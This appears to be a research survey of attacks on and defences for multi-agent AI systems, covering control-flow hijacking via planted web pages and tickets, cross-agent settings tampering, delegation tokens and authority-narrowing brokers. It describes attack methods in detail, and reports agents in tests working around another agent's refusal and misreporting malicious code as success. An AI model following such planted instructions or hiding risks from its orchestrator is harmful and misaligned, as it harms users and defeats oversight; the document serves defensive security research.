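Research on this attack began with *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), which tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent systems. A typical AutoGen team has one agent that reads files, one that browses the web, one that writes code and one that runs it. The attacker controls none of these agents and only writes a web page or file that the user later asks about.

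Agents send one another content, such as summaries, and status reports, such as error messages. An orchestrator uses the status reports to choose its next step. In these tests, the attacker's page imitated a status report that made calling the privileged, code-running agent look like the right next step. The browsing agent passed this on, the orchestrator treated it as genuine, and the privileged agent ran the attacker's program.

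Triedman and colleagues define the attack by its effect on the sequence of actions. Everything up to the moment when an agent reads the page stays the same, and the attacker chooses what follows:

- Normal run: orchestrator → browsing agent → orchestrator → answer to the user
- Hijacked run: orchestrator → browsing agent → orchestrator → code-running agent

The main test used a malicious web page. The table shows how often the system ran the attacker's code, with 60 runs for each combination:

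| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for these five set-ups, but it seems to have swapped its AutoGen averages with those for a different attack, one that used a file on the user's computer. The figures in the table give AutoGen averages of 67% to 77%.

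GPT-4o never ran this kind of code when a user asked for it directly, and it refused outright 72% of the time. But it ran the code in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through a web page and another agent. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse users' harmful requests therefore gave little protection against this attack.

Three older prompt-injection templates worked only 0% to 1% of the time on the same systems, and Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a separate kind of attack. Hijacking still fits the usual definition of prompt injection, but the planted instructions look like part of the system's own coordination.

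The attack worked equally well on AutoGen's Round-Robin set-up, which calls its agents in a fixed order instead of having an orchestrator choose the next one. Each agent could see part of what the others had done, so the false report still reached the agent that ran code. A screenshot of the malicious page, with no text for a filter to search, worked 27% to 36% of the time on AutoGen.

Some systems ran harmful code even after one of their agents had objected. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote it instead, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added a warning, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told it to go ahead.

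Triedman and colleagues also tried to steal personal data through Crew AI and succeeded 3% to 65% of the time. With the same sub-agents, a GPT-4o orchestrator always leaked data more often than a GPT-4o-mini one, probably because it was better at completing multi-stage attacks.

All four models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The weakness extends beyond the three frameworks, though. In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit. It attributes the weakness to privileged agents accepting unchecked output from less privileged ones. In one demonstration, a model screened web content for attacks but missed one that arrived by another route. Trail of Bits therefore recommends putting security checks in the software that connects the agents rather than inside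 any single agent.

### Why every handover can look valid

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a stranger's request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent, which has a valid credential for making payments and sends the money.

| Handover | What looks valid | What has gone wrong |
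|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | The user wants a summary | Nothing yet |
| Inbox to orchestrator | The orchestrator may read the inbox | A stranger wrote the message |
| Orchestrator to finance agent | The request comes from the agent's own orchestrator | The orchestrator has dropped the read-only limit |
| Finance agent to payment service | The credential is genuine | The user never authorised a payment |

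The payment service can confirm who is calling but not why. It has no record that the user asked only for a summary, or that the idea of a payment came from an email. If the orchestrator had passed on the user's limit, the finance agent would have had only the permissions common to both:

{read} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}.

The survey by Yang and colleagues also concludes that the violation in control-flow hijacking becomes clear only when someone traces the request's origin and the authority behind it through the whole run. This is because the input may be allowed, the intermediate task may look reasonable, and the final action may be valid for the agent that requested it.

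This is the confused deputy problem again, but it is harder to solve with agents than with ordinary programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives three reasons. First, a model's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance. Second, authority is spread across people, agents and services. Third, the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email, while an ordinary program receives an explicit call it can check.

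The privileged action can also be physical. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a household system in which a search agent got a trusted smart-lock agent to perform privileged actions for it. This could happen if the search agent's developer was malicious or if a benign search agent had read an attacker's text. Mao and colleagues found that an orchestrator may also hand over authority because of a sub-agent's displayed name.

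### Agents that are secure alone but not together

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a whole system is safe if each agent in it can resist hijacking on its own. The test uses CaMeL, in which a planning model writes a program before any tool returns untrusted text.

One experiment used a team of three agents, all running GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to summarize some job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database also contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The system sent the summary to the colleague, then emailed the details to the attacker.

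The protection worked inside the first two agents. Their planning models never saw the planted text, and both followed exactly the same plans with and without the attack. The protection failed when the orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent. Under CaMeL, each agent trusts its user's instructions, and the notification agent's user was the orchestrator. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted text as a trusted instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

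CaMeL ran without its optional rules on where data may go. A rule against emailing applicants' details to outsiders might have stopped the theft, but only if the details had kept their labels during the handover.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond one example. A system has control-flow integrity if it can follow only a plan set by the user's instruction and other trusted information. They prove that when agents call one another as tools, a team of two or more agents lacks this property if any tool returns untrusted data. This holds even if every agent has the property on its own. The proof makes mild assumptions about what users can ask for. It shows that at least one request would expose the system to hijacking, not that every request would.

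Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions but not the data. The agent's program can still pass the data to a tool. In the Lisbon trip, the booking agent's planner would read an instruction to book the chosen hotel without reading the hotel's own text.

On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built for teams of agents, they compared three levels of protection across five models:

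| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but 0.2% of the attacks, so it is worth doing. It also stopped the OMNI-LEAK database theft in all five trials, because that attack has to change the database agent's own plan. The remaining gap matters most when an attacker knows about it and targets it, as in the job-applicant test. Multi-CaMeL made the agents complete fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

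The 12.9% figure doesn't show how much models have improved since Triedman and colleagues' tests, because the two papers used different attacks and tasks. Yang and colleagues found that results are hard to compare across the field. Thirteen of the 44 evaluation works they audited calculate an attack success rate, but those 13 count different events, such as a message, an agent or a whole run.

### ControlValve

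Jha, Triedman and two colleagues proposed a different defence, ControlValve, in 2025. It limits which agents each agent may call, and under what conditions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that it works in two stages.

Before the agents start work, a language model uses only trusted information to draw a graph of the permitted calls between them. It also writes plain-language rules for each link. For the Lisbon trip, the graph might let the orchestrator call the research agent and then the booking agent, but not let the research agent call the booking agent directly. A rule on the link to the booking agent might allow one hotel payment within the user's budget.

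While the agents work, ControlValve checks every action twice. An ordinary program first confirms that the graph permits the call. A language model then judges whether the content and context of the call follow the rules for that link.

Like the policy check in Safin and colleagues' email system, the first check can't be influenced by an attacker's text. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the graph needs no link to the code-running agent, so the program can block the kind of hijacking that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated. The first check also shares the policy check's weakness, because a payment to the attacker's hotel follows the same permitted path as a legitimate one, and only the rules and the second model can distinguish the two.

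Checks that rely on a model's judgement of a request have proved insufficient. In *ORBIT* (2026), Hagag, Anderson and colleagues found that a model reviewing each action cut a compromised coding agent's success rate by 60 percentage points but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents.

ControlValve also depends on the quality of the original graph and rules. If they permit too much, the gap remains for the whole task. If they permit too little, the agents may be unable to change course after a genuine error, and that ability is one of the main reasons for using an orchestrator.

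### One coding agent that changes another's settings

An agent can borrow another's authority without sending it a message. Some programmers use two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review the other's work. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use one agent to change the other's settings. He described the attack in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

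Rehberger demonstrated this with GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both store their settings, including which outside tools they may use, in files. A prompt injection took over Copilot, which then altered Claude Code's settings. When the programmer next used Claude Code, it loaded the new settings and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings.

The attack works only if both agents have access to the same files and the first agent reads and follows the attacker's content. The first agent must also be able to write to the second's settings without asking the user. Finally, the programmer must open the second agent, and it must accept the new settings.

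Rehberger had shown that some coding agents could loosen their own restrictions, and the companies that make them had begun to prevent this. Willison (2025) points out that restrictions could still be loosened when several agents ran together. Each company had stopped its agent from changing its own settings, but not from changing the settings of other companies' agents. Full protection is harder because a company would need to know which files its competitors' agents rely on.

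Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft decided it was not severe enough to need an immediate fix, though the team might improve the protections later. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked in March 2026. Kaplan had experimented with it before learning of Rehberger's work, and found it effective even as agents became better at protecting their own settings.

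Rehberger recommends that agents propose changes to files before making them, or at least ask permission before touching hidden files, where many programs keep their settings. He also suggests storing each agent's settings where other agents can't easily reach them. Neither measure requires a model to recognise an attack.

### Agents that recruit one another in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist AI agents can find and call on one another when one can't finish a task alone. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an account of how an attacker could exploit this feature. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, had found the weakness earlier that year.

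Costello set up a test with an administrator and an ordinary user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. Acting as the ordinary user, he planted an instruction in his own ticket. When the administrator asked a harmless-looking agent to categorise that ticket, the agent enlisted a more powerful one that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where he could read them.

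By default, the agents ran with the administrator's privileges, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. The result resembles the OMNI-LEAK theft, but it happened in a commercial product. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents could find each other only if the underlying model supported agent discovery, the agents belonged to the same team, and each was marked as discoverable. All three settings were on by default. ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same team when a company deployed them in the same chat channel, so an administrator might not have realised that the agents could cooperate. The attack also required that the powerful agent's tools run without human approval and that a privileged user ask an agent to read the planted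 text.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". At the time of AppOmni's account, customers therefore had to change their settings to protect themselves.

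AppOmni advises companies to require human approval before agents edit records or send email. It also recommends giving each team only the agents needed for one kind of task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that edits records. This wouldn't stop the first agent from following a planted instruction, but it would limit what the attacker gained. AppOmni's third recommendation is continuous monitoring, which it has a commercial reason to promote because that same month it launched a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025).

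### Demonstrated weaknesses and known harm

Researchers carried out all of these attacks to test the systems. Triedman and colleagues worked in a controlled laboratory and attacked no live services. Rehberger and Costello showed that commercial products could fail in the same way, but neither describes an attack on a real customer. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists Costello's finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

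PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* reports a similar weakness in Google's Agent Development Kit. Text from an anonymous outsider could reach a privileged agent as if it were an internal message, and might have led to unauthorised changes in a company's code. PointGuard AI, which sells security products, says that the flaw has been fixed and that nobody has confirmed an attack on a working system.

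Yang and colleagues warn that a successful laboratory attack doesn't show that the same failure is common in practice. But a lack of confirmed victims is also weak evidence of safety, because this kind of attack can be hard to recognise afterwards. In Costello's test, the agents used the administrator's privileges to copy the restricted ticket. If a log recorded only whose privileges they used, the administrator would appear to have copied it.

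## Identity standards and the gaps they leave in a chain of delegation

A record of delegation has to show who asked, who is acting, for what purpose, within what limits and until when. Otherwise, someone reading it could blame the wrong person, as might have happened with a log in Costello's test. For the Lisbon trip, the record might show that the traveller asked for a hotel near a clinic and that the booking agent is acting for her on the orchestrator's instructions. It would also show that the agent may spend up to €600 on one booking and that its permission ends at 6 p.m. today.

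### Acting as the user or for the user

The quickest way to give an agent access to an account is to give it the password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly do this with personal and work accounts. If a traveller gives an agent her password for a hotel's website, the site can't distinguish the agent from her. If she later disputes a booking, the hotel can show that someone used her password, but not whether she or the agent did.

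*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the standard in 2020. When an agent impersonates a traveller, the hotel can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the hotel sees both names. The standard also allows impersonation to be limited, for example to an hour or a single use. This reduces the damage an agent can do, but the hotel still can't tell whether the agent or the traveller acted.

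An agent can also impersonate someone without being given their password. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that an agent running on a person's computer, under that person's account, can do whatever the account allows and leaves the same traces the person would.

### A worked example of token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user whether an app may see their calendar. If the user agrees, an authorisation server issues a token, and the app sends this token to the calendar service instead of a password. RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange one token for another, so that a program can call the next service in a chain on the same user's behalf.

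For the Lisbon hotel, the exchange could work like this:

1. The traveller logs in and approves the trip. The server gives the orchestrator a token with her as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
2. The orchestrator calls the booking agent and passes it this token.
3. The booking agent sends the server two tokens, the one it has just received and another that proves its own identity.
4. The server checks both and decides whether the booking agent may act for the traveller. If so, it issues a new token for the hotel's reservation service.

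Without its signature and a few other fields, the new token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "hotel-reservations",
  "scope": "book",
  "exp": 1796493600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person who asked. The outer "act" entry holds the current actor, the booking agent, and the entry nested inside it holds the previous one, the orchestrator. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost. The "aud" (audience) field limits the token to one service, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. The "exp" field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18:00 UTC on 5 December 2026.

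A token can also contain a "may_act" field, which identifies a party allowed to become the actor. If the orchestrator's token listed the booking agent there, then in step 4 the server could use the field to reject a request from any other agent.

RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that the issued token names the agent. If the booking agent leaves out the proof of its own identity in step 3, the result can only be impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server may choose whether to issue one that names both parties. A company that wants its logs to show which agent acted therefore has to configure its server to issue tokens that name both.

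### Earlier agents do not decide access

The hotel can see from the token that the orchestrator took part, but it can't use that fact to accept or refuse the booking. Jones and colleagues require any service that receives a token to base access decisions only on the outer fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only".

Suppose the hotel receives two tokens that differ only in their inner entries. In the first, the booking agent got its authority directly from the orchestrator. In the second, that authority passed through the research agent, which had read a stranger's web page. A hotel that follows the standard must treat the two tokens alike, although the second is much more likely to result from a hijacking.

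The rule probably exists because the hotel knows nothing about the traveller's other agents and so cannot judge them. The authorisation server is better placed to judge them, and the standard allows it to refuse an exchange on policy grounds. The nested entries are useful to the hotel only afterwards, when someone traces a disputed booking back through the chain.

The entries are also only as reliable as the server that wrote them. Servers usually sign the token as a whole, but the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. The hotel can't independently confirm that the orchestrator handed over the task.

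### Limits, cancellation and theft

RFC 8693 lets a server issue a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't require it to. Systems such as DelegateGuard try to enforce this narrowing.

The token also has no field for the purpose of the trip. Each service defines its own scopes, and a scope of "book" would allow a booking at any price. Fisher and Galluzzo describe an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that can express more detailed permissions, which might include the €600 limit.

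Cancelling a permission is harder than granting it. Jones and colleagues describe each exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If the traveller changes her mind at 17:05 and the server cancels the orchestrator's token, the booking agent's token may still work until 18:00. A server can pass the cancellation on, but the standard leaves this to each deployment. Short token lifetimes limit the problem. One example in the standard uses a token that expires after 60 seconds, which would leave the booking agent at most a minute to make an unwanted booking, but the agent would need a new token for any longer task.

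Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people often leave tokens unprotected in logs and settings files. A newer standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

### Authenticated delegation and SAGA

RFC 8693 was not written with AI agents in mind, and a service that follows it may not learn that the current actor is one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, argues for a stronger rule under which anyone who deals with an agent could verify that it is an AI agent, that it is acting for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

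In South and colleagues' design, the user creates a digital authorisation for one particular agent. The agent presents it to a website or another agent, which checks that it is genuine. The hotel then doesn't have to trust what the booking agent says about itself, but it does have to trust whoever vouches for the traveller's identity and the agent's. South and colleagues think this can work much like letting a calendar app read your appointments, but they argue that it requires more care because an agent acts on its own and can do much more.

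SAGA, a security architecture that Syros, Suri and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, relies on a central service called the Provider. Users register their agents with the Provider and set rules about which other agents may contact them. When one agent tries to contact another, the Provider applies those rules and helps the two set up a secure connection. The receiving agent then issues the caller a token that expires after a set time or number of uses, and checks it with each request.

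The Provider gives users a central place to control their agents, including cutting one off, but everyone has to trust it. If an attacker took it over, the rules would no longer protect anybody, and if it went offline, agents could not make new contacts.

Both designs establish who an agent is and what it may do, but an agent with valid credentials can still act dishonestly. A hotel's owner could compromise the booking agent so that it chooses his bad hotel, even though the traveller had given it permission to book. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to both authenticated delegation and systems that certify agents in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. Two of them, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, also worked on SAGA.

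In one study of groups of agents with no orchestrator, where each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another, a single malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail. The study's proposed remedy is a cryptographic record of every action and handover, which an auditing program examines afterwards, partly with a language model. The program detected 98% of the attacks and correctly identified the agent responsible. This is a strong result, although the tests assumed that malicious agents don't collude. The audit also happens too late to stop a payment.

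### Assuming that the model is already hijacked

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets a stricter test for identity systems. It assumes that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, can't use a stolen token, and leaves a record that shows who was responsible.

This premise rules out many common defences. If the attacker decides what the model writes, a standing instruction to refuse suspicious payments is worthless, and so is a content filter that the attacker might get past. A program outside the model that rejects payments over €600 still works. Some parts of the system must remain trustworthy, so Dantuluri and Sundi assume that the authorisation servers and the programs that enforce permissions work correctly, and that the system can reliably identify each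 agent's software.

A worst-case standard makes sense for payments, even though the best models now resist nearly all planted instructions in some tests. One failure can be expensive, and the developer can't predict which model or attack will be involved. The standard is less clearly worth the effort for an agent that only looks up opening hours.

They consider four threats:

| Threat | How it might look in the trip |
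|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A hotel listing persuades the booking agent to use its payment rights for the attacker |
| Token theft and replay | Someone copies the booking agent's token from a log and uses it elsewhere |
| Privilege escalation through prompt injection | The research agent reads a planted instruction and gains access to payments |
| Compromised sub-agent with too much authority | An attacker takes over the agent that converts currencies, which also has access to the user's card |

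From these threats they derive eight requirements and rate nine existing standards against them. The table shows their ratings for token exchange and for the authorisation rules in MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. "Partly or no" marks the three requirements for which the paper gives MCP different ratings in two places.

| Requirement | Token exchange | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace all authority back to a person | Yes | Partly |
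| Only ever narrow authority at a handover | Partly | No |
| Tie each credential to its holder | No | Partly |
| Make credentials expire quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly or no |
| Pass cancellations on promptly | No | Partly or no |
| Keep a complete record that shows any tampering | Partly | Partly or no |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement the most important, because a hijacked model that controls its own access will grant itself whatever the attacker wants.

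They conclude that the necessary parts already exist and that nobody has combined them for agents. But by their own ratings, none of the nine standards fully provides cancellation or a complete record, so a developer who combined all nine would still have to build those two. The pair based the ratings on their own reading of the documents, and they invite others to check the ratings.

### The default runtime and four frameworks

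To show what happens without these protections, Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime (the software that runs the agents) based on what they consider common practice. It gives the main agent one token with broad permissions, which the agent passes unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. The model decides whether each action is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against this runtime.

That outcome was almost certain, since the attacker controls the model, which is the only safeguard. The test shows that the design has no other defence, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

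The more informative question is whether real frameworks work in the same way. Dantuluri and Sundi examined four, using a different method for each kind:

| Framework | How they examined it | Built-in confinement |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
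| MCP | Read the July 2026 specification | Partial |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements in their default settings. The frameworks that Triedman and colleagues hijacked included CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so the missing controls are less a flaw than a task left to developers, who may not do it.

MCP's partial rating applies only to token theft. MCP requires each token to name the server it is for, so a token stolen from the hotel search tool won't work at the payment service. Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP as vulnerable to the other three threats.

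They cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits. By default, none of the three checks the details of each action, such as the amount of a payment, before carrying it out. They also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet. Over 40% offered their tools to anyone without a login, and all 119 OAuth-protected servers that Zhou's team tested had at least one authentication flaw. For many companies, then, the immediate problem is that they use the standards incorrectly or not at all.

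### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi's solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that every tool call must pass through. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks this token before each tool call without consulting a model, and it records the delegation chain. If someone cancels a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

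The broker stopped all four attacks and 11 attempts to defeat its own design. In another test, it rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but this adds little evidence because guessing a valid digital signature is practically impossible. At most, the test could have revealed a careless programming error.

In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with the broad token could take any of 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could take only the actions its sub-task required, an average of 1.5. These figures also follow from the set-up, but they illustrate a real advantage of the broker. Adding another thousand tools would give a compromised sub-agent with the broad token a thousand more ways to do damage, but would not increase the damage it could do with the broker.

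Like the policy check in Safin and colleagues' email system, the broker allows any permitted action, even one the agent takes for a false reason. The paper's claim to have stopped the confused deputy therefore holds only by its own standard, which is that the agent does not exceed its authority. A narrower grant, such as permission to pay one named hotel, would help, but the choice of hotel would have to be sound before the broker issues the token.

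The broker also depends on reliable identification, which Dantuluri and Sundi report as a known assumption of the design. In another test, an attacker who could pass as the victim's software successfully used a stolen token.

Checking a token took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a reason to avoid using a broker. Running the extra identity systems is a bigger burden. Nobody has yet tested this broker with a live model or inside any of the four frameworks, and its code is not public. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

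### IETF drafts on delegation chains

Through the IETF, engineers have proposed extensions to RFC 8693 that would make the record of earlier actors more useful. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking a chain. They define six options, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees (all of it, part of it or only the current actor) and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified.

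Showing a recipient, such as a hotel, only part of the delegation chain protects privacy, because a full list of agents could reveal how the traveller's assistant works or that it consulted a medical agent. But it also leaves the recipient with less information to check.

Several kinds of OAuth token can carry an "act" entry, but there is no consistent way to write it across them. There is also no standard way to mark whether an actor is an AI agent or another kind of party, which is the first thing South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify. McGuinness (2026) proposes a common format for both in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

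Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and each version expires after about six months unless its authors renew it. Prasad and colleagues' version of 15 June 2026 expires on 17 December. They had addressed an April version to a different IETF working group, so they were still seeking a group to take on the proposal this year. McGuinness's version of 30 April was set to expire on 1 November.

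Fisher and Galluzzo mention two related efforts. Transaction Tokens would carry details of the original authorisation through a chain of calls, to help ensure that authority shrinks at each handover. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) project builds on existing ways to identify running software.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative helps industry develop standards, supports open protocols, and researches agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce voluntary guidelines.

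The work most relevant to delegation began twelve days earlier, when NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened a draft paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The centre proposes to show how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions about how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can predict which actions it will need to take, and how to trace its actions back to a person's approval.

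The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for Galluzzo's conference talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In an August post that draws on those responses, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. They also warn against relying too much on human approval. If a user clicks "allow" out of habit, the log records approval of an action the user never considered.

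NIST has since finished one directly useful document, its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), published on 15 September. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, not only those that agents use. A second blog post on agents, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October.

The main project is still at an early stage. In November 2026, its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in much of the page.) The centre had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but it was still using feedback to decide what the project should cover and whether to build a demonstration.

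Work on agent identity may cover office tasks before personal ones such as the Lisbon trip. Booth and colleagues plan to begin with agents inside companies, where the company can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources and agents that belong to individuals, although later phases could cover individuals' agents. Fisher and Galluzzo add that consumers are harder to protect, because a business such as a hotel has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent.

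## DelegateGuard, Bounded Agents and SentinelAgent: enforcing limits on delegated authority

Identity standards such as OAuth token exchange can record who handed a task to whom, but they don't require authority to shrink at each handover. Three systems published in 2026 add this requirement: SentinelAgent (April), Bounded Agents (August) and DelegateGuard (October). Each puts a program between the agents and their tools, and an action goes ahead only if this program allows it.

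### The intersection rule

All three systems enforce attenuation, so authority never grows at a handover. Suppose the Lisbon traveller lets her assistant search for hotels, book one and read her passport details. The orchestrator passes on only searching and booking. The booking agent has its own account with a travel agency, and that account has ten permissions, including booking, cancelling and issuing refunds, but not searching. The agent may use only what all three sets share:

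{search, book, read passport} ∩ {search, book} ∩ {book, cancel, refund, seven others} = {book}.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for governing agents, states this rule for a chain of any length. If a₀ is the user's authority and a₁ to aₖ are those of the agents below her, the last agent acts under

a₀ ∩ a₁ ∩ … ∩ aₖ.

Adding an agent adds one more set to the intersection, which can remove permissions but can't create any. If no permissions are left, the workflow stops. If someone withdraws a permission anywhere in the chain, every agent below that point loses it too.

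The rule works only if the tools follow it. The travel agency's system would normally check the booking agent's account and grant all ten permissions. Besanson therefore requires tools to act under the authority of the whole chain, not the sub-agent's own credentials.

Some limits depend on information that the sub-agent doesn't have. For instance, the booking agent may not know how much of the budget the flight has used. SARC checks such limits as close to the action as the available information allows, which here probably means at the orchestrator.

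Besanson tested SARC in 50 runs of 1,000 simulated purchase orders each, and no order above the spending limit went through without approval. The simulation did not test the intersection rule or prompt injection, so the support for the rule comes from set logic.

### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker agent. A clause planted in the contract instructs the agents to first send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside address. A worker that obeys could send the data itself, create another agent with wider permissions than its own, or keep working after the user cancels the task.

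DelegateGuard controls each agent through a capability, an unforgeable grant that permits named actions on named resources. The grant identifies its holder, sets a purpose and limits how many levels of delegation there can be below the holder. It also lists the kinds of data, operations and destinations that the holder may use. In the contract example, the two grants differ like this:

| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Worker |
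|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user |

If the orchestrator tries to create a worker that is also allowed to write to an outside address, DelegateGuard immediately blocks the request because the orchestrator doesn't have that permission itself.

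DelegateGuard treats a purpose only as a name in a hierarchy, where "format" counts as part of "summarise". It compares these names and does not judge what an agent is trying to achieve.

Connectors, the programs that link agents to sources such as an email account, label the data. A connector marks a private email as private regardless of the email's contents, and an agent can't remove the label. Another trusted program, the adapter, writes the first grant from a template for that kind of task. Adding an outside destination requires the user's confirmation or a company rule.

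DelegateGuard checks tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to delegate further. Data keeps its label when an agent reads it from memory. These checks control only what passes through them, so a company must also stop agents from opening their own internet connections.

In the basic test, Tran-Truong and colleagues combined five office tasks, three places to plant an instruction and three kinds of violation to create 45 attacks. DelegateGuard blocked all of them and allowed all 45 legitimate versions. This mainly confirms that the code works, since every attack broke a rule that the program checks directly.

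The researchers then gave the planted instructions to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard stopped every proposal. Stronger models would probably resist more often, but DelegateGuard's protection does not depend on the model resisting.

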